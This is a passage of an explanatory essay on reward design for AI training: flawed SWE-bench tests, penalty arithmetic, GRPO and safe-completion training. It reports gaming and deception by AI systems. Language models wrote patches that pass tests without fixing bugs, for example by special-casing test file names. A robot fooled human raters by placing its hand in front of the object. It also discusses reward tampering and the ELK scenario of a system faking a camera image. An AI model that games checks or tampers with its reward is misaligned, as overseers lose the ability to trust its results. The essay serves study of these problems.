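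The 59.4 per cent applies to tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests should be most common among such tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500 if none of the others had a fault. METR, which studies what AI systems can do, found a much lower rate in a different sample. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 patches that the tests had rejected. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those issues. Neither figure establishes the false-block rate of SWE-bench tests in general.

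The same tests also accept wrong patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack 49 of the tasks by writing patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as vulnerable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the human programmer's fix when both ran on the same inputs. One successful patch set up a secure database connection only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

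| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch behaving differently | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The right-hand column is the safer count, since a patch can differ from the human fix in some unrelated way and still be valid. Both attackers faced the same tests, so a vulnerability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. The attackers also saw the tests and the first 30 lines of the human fix, which a model in training would not see. When Rajan withheld those lines, the newer model's rate fell from 57.8 to 32.0 per cent. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so the exact percentages may not hold for the other ten.

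Even if a task's tests could accept a wrong patch, coding systems may rarely submit one. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often passing patches are wrong by running stricter tests on 11,041 passing patches submitted by the 30 top-ranked systems. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78 per cent), and the leading system's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. In one task, the fix had to convert a database password to text. The original tests only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

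The distinction matters just as much for training data. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that a plausible wrong patch still earned full reward on nearly a third of the training tasks checked. Rajan examined 873 patches that tests had accepted into the training data of an open coding model. Of these, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the bug description. A language model that reviewed the differences judged only 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches to be wrong, though no person checked its judgements. Rajan's 6.9 per cent estimates how often the gate was wrong about patches it accepted, whereas the *Arctic-SWE* figure is the share of tasks on which the gate could fail.

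METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68 per cent of human-written patches that the projects had once merged. Some of the rejections were for untidy code or a breach of the project's conventions. An untidy patch that works is a correct pass if the condition is "fixes the bug", but a false pass if the condition is "good enough to merge", which the tests don't measure.

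### Repairing one error and causing the other

Stricter tests can reduce false passes, but they can also reject valid patches. The new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6 per cent) required details specific to the reference fix until Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure is the share of tasks with a bad test. The share of valid patches that those tests would reject could be higher or lower.

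Rajan found the same problem when a language model wrote tests to block known wrong patches. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 61.9 per cent also rejected the correct human-written fix. Running every new test on that fix catches these mistakes, but it can't catch a test that accepts the human-written fix and rejects a different correct one, which is the fault OpenAI found most often.

Another possible way to repair false blocks is to tell the model what the tests require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 training tasks in which two AI systems wrote alternative patches to see whether the tests would reject them. The audit flagged 1,091 tasks (48 per cent) as having tests that may reject a correct patch. In nearly every case, the authors kept the tests and added the missing requirement to the task description. For example, a test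 that looks for a function named `get_annotation` becomes fair if the description tells the model to call that function.

This changes the condition to match the signal. That is harmless when the missing detail is a function's name. For the grocery robot, it would mean replacing "strikes nobody" with "puts no pressure on the bumper". The gate would then make no errors, but it would protect people no better than before.

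Even carefully repaired tests can still accept wrong patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a search for similar flaws in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Rajan reports that the benchmark's maintainers later spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacks still got wrong patches past the repaired tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

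### When the system can influence the signal

An early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which replaced the hand-written reward with human judgement. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A program learned to predict their choices, and the system trained to raise the predicted score. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

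OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The condition was a grip on the object, but the signal was a person's impression of a flat picture, in which a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

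Christiano and colleagues allowed for random mistakes by including in their formula a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. That helps when one viewer is careless, but here any viewer would see the same misleading picture, and asking more people would have produced more approval. The robot did not need any idea of deceiving someone, because placing the hand in front of the object earned approval and training therefore made it more common.

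Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, analyse such cases with causal graphs, which are diagrams where an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an action affects the state of the world, and that state determines what the system observes, including its reward. For a gated reward, the designer hopes for a single chain:

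action → condition → signal → reward

The sensors, the program that computes the reward and the system itself are all physical parts of the world in which the system acts. An action may therefore change the signal, or the rule that reads it, without changing the condition. The system could then open the gate without making the condition true, which is called reward tampering. For example, a grocery robot that can cover its bump sensor gets a reward of 1.0 for a fast trip with a collision, compared with 0.60 for a careful trip.

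Everitt and Hutter extend the usual graph to cover a system that damages or rewrites part of itself, including its reward function. They add the system's policy at each moment as a separate node, with arrows into it from the state of the world and from the system's last action.

They also define how far a system's goal is from its designer's. Let u be the value that the designer places on a course of events and ũ the value that the system's own formula gives it, with both put on the same scale. The misalignment is the expected size of the difference,

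E[ |u − ũ| ]

where the average runs over the events that the system's actual behaviour brings about. The same faulty sensor can therefore matter very little for one policy and a great deal for another. If the robot never approaches people from behind, the missing rear sensor contributes nothing to the average. If the robot always reverses through crowds, it may account for nearly all of it.

The white lines worked because people could see what had gone wrong once they looked more carefully. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes cases where looking more carefully doesn't help. In its example, an AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond, and the owners judge the result by a camera. The system could keep a thief out, or it could let the thief take the diamond while a picture in front of the camera shows it still in place. The camera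 records the same image either way, so a gate that checks whether the camera shows the diamond gives both outcomes full reward. Extra cameras make the trick harder, but the system might learn to fool those too.

The system may nevertheless have the missing information, since it had to work out what its actions would do in order to choose them. The report asks how to train it to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there. The system could report what it has worked out or what a person watching the camera would believe, and both ways of answering fit the training examples equally well. The two answers agree in every case people can check, so rewarding correct answers does not favour the truthful one. They differ only when the camera has misled everyone, and then nobody knows which answer to reward.

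*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduced four text datasets, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. The task was to take examples in which every measurement indicated success and separate the real successes from those where something had interfered with the measurements. The paper's methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable results. A designer could connect such a detector to a gate, so that suspected tampering also scores zero. The detector's verdict would then be part of the signal, and a system that learned to influence it would earn the full reward despite tampering.

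## Setting the arithmetic: what a score of zero deters and what it does not

Suppose the grocery robot's gate closes whenever the robot hits someone and at no other time. A collision then scores zero, but whether that deters the robot depends on what its other options score.

### Risk traded for reward

Suppose a safe route earns a task score of 10. A faster route earns 12, but one trip in ten ends in a collision and scores zero. The faster route's expected reward is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so training favours it even though the gate correctly zeroes the reward for every collision.

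If p is the chance of a violation, the risky plan has the higher expected reward whenever

(1 − p) × T<sub>risky</sub> > T<sub>safe</sub>

or, rearranged, whenever p is below 1 − T<sub>safe</sub>/T<sub>risky</sub>. For scores of 10 and 12, the break-even risk is 16.7 per cent. If the risky plan earns twice as much as the safe one, it is 50 per cent. To rule out a risk of one collision in ten thousand trips, the chain would have to make sure that no risky plan scores more than about 0.01 per cent above the best safe one.

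Multiplying every task score by 100 doesn't change whether taking a risk raises the expected score, because only the ratio of the scores matters. A more capable robot loses more when the condition fails and its score drops to zero, but it may also gain more by taking the risk.

A score of zero deters risk least when the only safe option is to do nothing. On an icy day, a robot that stays in the depot earns zero, the same as one that hits someone. A trip with a 99 per cent chance of a collision still has an expected reward above zero, so the robot scores better on average by going out.

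*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that exposes this problem in any reward function. The designer calculates the break-even crash rate, at which driving and not driving score equally, and compares it with a rate people would accept. Knox and colleagues applied the check to published rewards for self-driving cars, and even the most risk-averse one had a break-even rate 2,000 times their estimated crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. For a gated reward that gives an idle car zero, the break-even rate is 100 per cent.

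*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) states that if a violation scores even slightly less than the task reward, the best-scoring policy is also the safest. This theorem seems to contradict the points above, but its proof gives every safe run the same constant task reward and counts a run that ends in a violation as penalised from its first step, so a risky plan has nothing to gain. The result does not cover a robot that can earn 12 instead of 10, or one that can fail to deliver without hurting anyone.

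### When zero is an improvement

If task scores can be negative, a policy that is certain to violate the condition may still score highest. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four positions, where every step loses 1 point. The goal is two steps from the start, so reaching it scores −2. A hazard is one step from the start. If a gate gives the run zero for entering the hazard, the best policy is to walk straight into it.

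Adding a constant to the task score, as Mhamed and Gu do, solves this problem and also changes how much risk is worth taking. If the constant is k, then

G × (T + k) − k = G × T − k × (1 − G)

Adding k before multiplying is the same as imposing a penalty of k for each violation, because subtracting k from every outcome does not change their ranking. With k = 20, the safe route scores 30, which is now more than the risky route's 0.9 × 32 = 28.8. The break-even risk falls from 16.7 to 6.25 per cent. The idle robot also scores 20, well above the zero for a robot that has hit someone. The equivalence holds when each trip gets a single score. If the robot receives the constant at every step, it can also raise its score by making its trips longer.

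Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, instead use different multipliers for positive and negative rewards. With its adjustable weight set to 1, the method multiplies a positive reward by 1 − Q and a negative one by Q, where Q is the estimated chance of a future failure. A reward of −5 becomes −0.5 when that chance is 10 per cent and −4.5 when it is 90 per cent, so danger no longer cancels the penalty. However, the penalty disappears when Q is zero, so a robot in no danger is not penalised for wasting its battery.

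The multiplier can also go below zero. In *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025), it depends on the expected number of violations in a run. With the settings in the paper's illustration and a limit of 25 violations, the multiplier is 1 at no violations, about 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. At 26 violations, a reward of 1 therefore becomes −2, which is a stronger deterrent than zero. But a reward of −1 becomes +2, so the formula works as a penalty only if the original reward is positive.

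### One step or the whole trip

A designer also has to choose how much of the reward a violation removes. Suppose a trip covers ten streets, each worth 1 point. On one street, the robot can push through a crowd, hit someone, and save enough time to serve extra customers worth 2 points. If the gate applies to each street, the robot loses 1 point and gains 2, for a total of 11 instead of 10. If the gate covers the whole trip, hitting someone reduces the total to zero.

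The whole-trip gate is clearly better here, but it creates a different incentive when the robot can't remove the risk. Suppose every street carries a 10 per cent chance of a collision, and the robot can stop at any time and keep what it has earned. The expected reward for planning to cover n streets is

n × 0.9<sup>n</sup>

This is 3.49 for ten streets and 2.43 for twenty. On a twenty-street route, the robot therefore does best to stop about halfway. By then it has a 65 per cent chance of having hit someone, since 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65. Staying in the depot would avoid this risk but earn nothing.

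### After the gate has closed

Once a robot has hit someone, a whole-trip gate fixes its reward at zero, so stopping to call for help scores the same as driving on and hitting a second person. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* includes a rule that fixes the reward after a violation, which likewise removes any reward for limiting the damage.

A whole-trip gate can stop favouring safer driving before a collision happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes a car going too fast to avoid a pedestrian even if it brakes at once, and calls such a state irrecoverable. In that state, braking and accelerating both score zero, although the speed of impact may decide whether the pedestrian survives.

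Training also often leaves out what happens after a violation. In the simulations that Thomas and colleagues use, a violation ends the run. A robot trained this way never practises what to do after a collision, but a real robot is still moving at that point and has to act.

Giving worse violations lower scores would restore the incentive. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish violations by severity, and note that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby. The designer could let the reward fall below zero with each further injury, or use a graded gate that closes only partly for minor harm.

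### What a graded gate lets the system buy

OpenAI's reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so doubling the helpfulness makes up for halving the safety. Extra helpfulness can therefore make up for a violation that is more than mild. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.45, more than the 0.40 for a fully safe answer with helpfulness 0.4.

The designer can make it less rewarding to give up safety for helpfulness by squaring the safety score. A half-safe answer with helpfulness 0.9 then scores 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.225. It loses to a fully safe answer with helpfulness above 0.225, but still beats one with helpfulness 0.2.

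Zhang and Guo had a practical reason to prefer a gradual multiplier. They begin with a rule that gives the full reward up to the limit and a large penalty beyond it. Training relies on measuring how a small change in estimated risk would change the reward. This can't be measured usefully at a sudden jump, so they use a smooth formula instead.

The main score in the driving simulator CARLA is the percentage of a route that a car completes, multiplied by a graded factor for each infraction. *LangProp* (2024) lists the factors.

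| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, while a car that stops after 45 per cent of the route with no infractions scores 45. A car that runs two red lights and finishes also scores less than the one that hit a pedestrian, because each red light multiplies its score by 0.7, leaving it with 49.

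Because the factors multiply, a car can also raise its score by stopping early. Suppose it will hit one vehicle in each quarter of the route. It scores 15 if it stops after the first quarter, 18 after the second and 16.2 after the third, but only 13 if it finishes. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) identify this incentive as a design flaw and propose a different metric. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard has since changed the infraction penalty to encourage route completion.

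### How large a penalty would be enough

A designer who finds zero too weak a deterrent can replace it with a penalty of −C. Massiani and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, but Thomas and colleagues derived a penalty that is large enough under certain assumptions.

Their calculation multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. If the same reward r arrives at every step forever, the total value is r/(1 − γ).

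They assume that

- the engineer has correctly listed every unsafe state;
- each action has a certain outcome, with no randomness;
- a system in an irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe one within H steps, whatever it does;
- the task reward at each step lies between r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>max</sub>;
- a system that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step, whatever it does.

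Consider an unsafe action. At best, the system collects the maximum reward for H steps and then receives −C forever. The total is

[r<sub>max</sub> × (1 − γ<sup>H</sup>) − C × γ<sup>H</sup>] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the system can stay safe forever. At worst it receives the minimum reward at every step, for a total of

r<sub>min</sub> / (1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough if the best unsafe total is below the worst safe total. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

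C > (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) / γ<sup>H</sup> − r<sub>max</sub>

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, γ<sup>H</sup> is about 0.904. If rewards run from 0 to 1, C must exceed 0.106, so the guarantee does not cover an absorbing score of zero. For the guarantee to hold with C = 0, the safe reward must stay above about 9.6 per cent of the maximum. This is because a doomed system can collect ten steps of full reward before it fails, and those steps are worth about 9.6 per cent of the value of receiving full reward forever.

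The longer a system can keep earning before it fails, the weaker zero becomes. The table keeps γ at 0.99.

| Steps before failure (H) | Lowest safe reward at which zero is covered, as a share of the maximum | C needed when rewards run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.106 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.73 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 151 |

The bound guarantees safety in the worst case, so a smaller penalty may work in a particular task. The figures assume that the penalty recurs at every step. A designer who applies it only once, at the end of the run, must divide it by 1 − γ, which turns 0.106 into 10.6. If a whole-trip gate also cancels the reward earned before the failure, a plan that is certain to fail scores zero, so any safe plan with a positive score beats it, but this protection depends on outcomes being certain.

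The calculation also requires correct predictions of what the system's actions will do. For a system that has to learn these effects, Thomas and colleagues use a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and assume that the true one is always in the set. The system plans for the worst state in the set. Their guarantee applies only where some action still looks good enough under this worst-case prediction. They expect this condition to fail in situations far from the system's past experience.

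### When outcomes are random

If a violation happens only some of the time, the penalty has to be larger to have the same effect. For the routes worth 10 and 12, the safe one wins when

C > [12 × (1 − p) − 10] / p

With a collision risk of 10 per cent, C must exceed 8. At 1 per cent it must exceed 188, and at 0.1 per cent it must exceed 1,988. The required penalty rises as the risk falls because the robot rarely incurs it on a low-risk route but collects the extra task score almost every time.

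Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their bound for random outcomes, but it doesn't work as stated. They compare an action whose long-run risk can be kept below p with one that leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. For non-negative rewards, their inequality has a solution only if q × γ<sup>H</sup> exceeds p. But q can't exceed p, as they note, so no positive C satisfies the inequality. The argument could still work where there is a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions.

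*ROSARL* approaches randomness differently. A system may be unable to avoid every violation, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. They then look for a score for unsafe states that makes the best-scoring policy safe in this sense for any task reward between R<sub>min</sub> and R<sub>max</sub>. Their answer is any score below

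min { R<sub>min</sub>, (R<sub>min</sub> − R<sub>max</sub>) × D / K }

D, the diameter, is the longest average time a run takes to reach an end state, over all starting points and all policies that eventually finish. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a starting point where their chances of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

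Switching to a safer policy may sacrifice up to D steps' worth of reward, but it lowers the chance of the penalty by at least K from some starting point. K times the penalty must therefore outweigh D times the range of rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and D is 20, the penalty must be below −20 when K is 1 and below −2,000 when K is 0.01. In the four-position example, Nangue Tasse and colleagues add a parameter p for randomness and find that K is 1 − 2p, so raising p from 0 to 0.45 makes the required penalty ten times as large for the same D.

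The theorem does not apply when K is zero, and K is zero if two policies differ only in how the robot parks, because they have the same chance of a collision. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' four-position example, a milder penalty still makes the best-scoring policy safe for some values of p, which contradicts their claim that any milder penalty leaves it unsafe.

K and D are hard to measure, so the practical algorithm sets the penalty from the lowest and highest values the system has estimated so far. This amounts to treating K as 1. When outcomes are random, the algorithm relies on accidents during training to push the penalty up.

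Even the right penalty can't remove risk that the system doesn't control. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their algorithm in a grid where a system starts next to lava and sometimes makes a random move instead of the one it chose. As random moves became more frequent, the system learned a larger penalty but ended up in the lava more often.

Minimising risk can also mean abandoning the task. If parking in the depot counts as a safe way to end a trip, a grocery robot minimises risk by never leaving. To avoid this, the chain would have to decide how much risk a delivery is worth, a decision that a very large penalty seemed to make unnecessary. Constrained optimisation makes that decision explicit by setting a separate limit on violations.

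### Why very large penalties slow learning

A designer who can't compute the right penalty might choose an enormous one. This is safe in theory, but a system learns from a limited number of attempts, and rare large penalties make those attempts harder to learn from.

Suppose a route earns 10 points and has a 1 per cent chance of a collision. If a collision scores zero, the standard deviation of the reward per trip is about 1. If it scores −1,000, the standard deviation is about 100, and the robot needs about 10,000 trips instead of one to estimate the route's average reward with a standard error of 1 point. Most small samples will contain no collision and make the route look excellent, but a single collision in a small sample will make it look terrible.

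A large penalty can also stop the robot from exploring. After a few collisions near a busy crossing, it may avoid the whole area and never find the safe way across. Thomas and colleagues found that raising C substantially reduced violations during training but slowed progress on the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried scores from −5 to 0 for entering the lava. The system learned unsafe policies when the penalty was small and took longer to settle on any policy when it was large.

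### When every answer in a group scores zero

Many language models learn by a method in which neither zero nor a penalty has any effect on its own. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same request, and the training procedure compares them with each other. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the usual formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

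advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, the average is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.26. The last answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training makes the passing answer more likely and the violations less likely.

If all four answers violate the policy, they all score 0. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. Some versions add a separate term that keeps the model close to a reference model, and only that term can still change the model. It does not help if the reference model also violates the policy on this request.

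If every answer in a group fails, replacing the zeros with −100 changes nothing, because the group average also falls to −100. In mixed groups, a large penalty can shrink the differences in advantage between passing answers. Suppose three answers pass with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and a fourth violates the policy. If the violation scores 0, the best answer's advantage is 1.25 higher than that of the other two passing answers. If the violation scores −100, the gap shrinks to 0.009, because the penalty inflates the standard deviation. The model then learns to avoid the violation but learns almost nothing about which safe answer is better.

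A gate makes it more common for every answer in a group to score zero. Suppose a model completes a task in 30 per cent of its answers, the task score is either 0 or 1, and 20 per cent of answers pass the gate, independently of whether they complete the task. Without the gate, about 6 per cent of groups of eight answers contain only zeros. With the gate, only 6 per cent of answers score above zero, so 61 per cent of groups contain only zeros.

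Larger groups help, but not if passing answers are very rare. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that with 128 answers per group and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about 98.7 per cent of groups produce no update.

Groups in which every answer earns full marks also produce no update, but in those cases the model has little left to correct. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the overall effect as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on requests that the model sometimes gets right. With a safety gate, the model therefore gets no correction on requests where it always breaks the policy.

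*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies, including DAPO and RL-ZVP. DAPO detects groups with identical rewards and resamples until it finds a group with mixed rewards. RL-ZVP builds a learning signal from the model's uncertainty about each word, even when all the rewards are the same. Resampling works well when the model passes fairly often, but at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes 10,000 answers on average to find one that passes.

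## Training with a gate: what it repairs and what it leaves

Several research groups have compared the same language model trained on a gated reward and on some other reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a particularly detailed comparison. The authors first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of checklist criteria for medical answers. The model's coverage (the checklist score) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness, scored on the physicians' separate criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run with measurements along the way, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

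The trained model also wrote answers about four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

The authors' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each question into two to five groups. The groups follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go next. If q<sub>i</sub> is 1 when an answer meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, then

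group score = q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>

and the reward is a weighted average of the group scores. ProRubric therefore multiplies within groups and adds between them. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that voids the group however good the rest of the answer is, such as delaying urgent care. In practice nobody computes the product. A judge model reads a paragraph describing the group and returns a single yes or no.

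Grouping changes what the model gains by meeting one more criterion. Suppose a group has four criteria and the model meets each of them half the time, independently. Raising one of these rates from 50 to 60 per cent increases the chance of passing the group by only 1.25 percentage points. If the model meets each of the other three 90 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds 7.3 points. The reward for an easy extra, such as a reminder to stay hydrated, is therefore small until the model usually meets the other criteria in the group.

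The table gives the average of three training runs for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
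| ProRubric with all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Original checklist, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures. In reply to the message about the baby, the model trained on ProRubric wrote 5,300 characters and met both physicians' criteria. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 45.8 on appropriateness after training on ProRubric and 29.5 after training on the weighted sum. The physicians' criteria were not part of the reward, so the gate's definition does not guarantee these gains.

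ProRubric both rewrites the criteria and groups them, so better wording might have explained the improvement. But grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, compared with 10.8 for the full method. Wording mattered more in science questions, where ProRubric scored 7.5 points above the weighted sum and grouping the original criteria gained at most 3.2.

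The last rows of the table are less favourable to a strict gate. Giving each group partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and so did asking the judge to read the whole original checklist and give one score from 1 to 10, which involves no gate. The paper therefore does not claim that a hard requirement is the better design. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

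Other attempts to repair the weighted sum did little to raise appropriateness. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate ones left it at 25.3. Halving the maximum answer length made answers 42 per cent shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. A still larger weight on the critical criteria might have worked, as a large enough one does in the grocery robot's case.

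### Why the gated model stayed below the untrained one

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper attributes this to the reward remaining additive between groups, which lets a model raise its score by adding material. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. In the same paper, adding correct but unrequested material to the untrained model's medical answers raised the weighted-sum reward by 22.7 points and lowered the share of answers that passed a redundancy check by 25 points.

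One of the paper's own variants counts against this explanation. It puts every criterion in one group, which removes the addition between groups of criteria, yet appropriateness was 36.9 and answers still averaged 9,600 characters. However, this variant had a weaker learning signal, because in about two-thirds of its groups of sampled answers, every answer got the same reward.

A criterion missing from the condition may explain more of the gap. The authors tried adding one criterion to every checklist, requiring the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum. For the weighted sum, the extra criterion helped nearly as much as grouping all the existing ones. The authors don't count it as part of their method, because it requires nearly the same thing as the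 physicians' criteria. Even so, the gain with ProRubric shows that a gate can miss a lot when no criterion covers the fault.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the untrained model also helped. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5, while the weighted sum reached only 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. With a penalty four times as strong, both models stayed much closer to the untrained one and learned little.

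Reinforcement learning wasn't the best way to improve the medical answers. Fine-tuning the 4B model to imitate a set of high-scoring example answers gave an appropriateness of 66.3, with coverage level with ProRubric's. But the fine-tuned model's score fell by 5.7 points on a medical exam and by 5.1 on a set of hard science questions. ProRubric's exam score hardly changed, and its science score rose by 2.8.

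These appropriateness scores all come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where the average physician scored 0.65, but it did noticeably worse than physicians on complex answers. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave 33.7 to the untrained model, 14.4 to the weighted sum and 20.3 to ProRubric, so the gate again recovered roughly a third of the loss. The judges also compared pairs of answers without a checklist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs where it had a clear preference, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in four-fifths. Whether the gated training improved the answers overall therefore depends on the judge, but the weighted sum made them worse according to both.

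### Safe completions at OpenAI

The medical study tests gates on quality. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 is closer to the gates a safety designer would want, because it multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same architecture, pre-training corpus and amount of safety training. One was trained to recognise when to refuse, and the other to give "safe completions", which help as far as the content policy allows. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking.

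o3 and GPT-5 responded differently to a question about igniting fireworks. When a user asked in technical language for the exact specifications of a remote firing circuit, o3 supplied them, but it refused when the user asked for the same details after opening with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the technical version, but it pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

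For the main test, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A grading model marked each answer as safe or unsafe under the content policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The researchers reported results separately for benign prompts, malicious prompts and "dual-use" prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear.

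In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds.

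The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the grading scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one that offers a useful alternative can score 3. A model that learns to add advice to its refusals will gain a point or more without answering any more of the question. OpenAI wanted that change, but it is a smaller achievement than the same gain on a benign question.

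In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model did worse in one respect, giving slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra ones were probably mild, because safe-completion models' unsafe answers were generally less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

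Such percentages can mislead, because extra mild failures lower the share of severe ones even if the number of severe ones stays the same. If 10 of 20 unsafe answers are severe, the share is 50 per cent, and 20 more mild failures would reduce it to 25 per cent. Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the main set of prompts using percentages of all answers, not just unsafe ones, and again found a shift from severe to milder harm.

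Three to five reviewers also compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so they could disagree with its idea of safety.

| | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
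| Production pair: o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Production pair: GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

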